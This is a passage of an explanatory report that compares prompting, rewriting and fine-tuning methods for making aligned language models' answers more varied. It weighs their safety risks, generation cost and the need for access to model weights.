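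Prompting is the safest choice because it doesn't change the model's weights. Darling and MoDA start from models that have already had safety training, but Maini and colleagues found that even harmless further training can weaken it. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that more varied answers may include more misleading or unsafe ones, and recommends adding checks in areas such as medicine and law. Six different answers about a drug dose give six chances for a dangerous one, even if an aligned model wrote them all.

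The methods differ less in generation time and compute than they first appear to. Rewriting doubles the text a system produces, and BACo took a little over twice as long per answer as an aligned model. Training is a fixed cost that a developer spreads over every later answer. A company that writes millions of texts can therefore justify Darling or MoDA more easily than a teacher who needs 50 exercises, for whom a list is enough.

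Access to weights is the harder limit, since few people can run a commercial assistant's base model. Most of the tests in this section used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, so they are weak evidence about the leading assistants of 2026. Springer and colleagues found that larger aligned models write less varied stories. If that also holds for the leading assistants, the gap in variety between base and aligned models will be widest for the models whose base versions outsiders cannot get.
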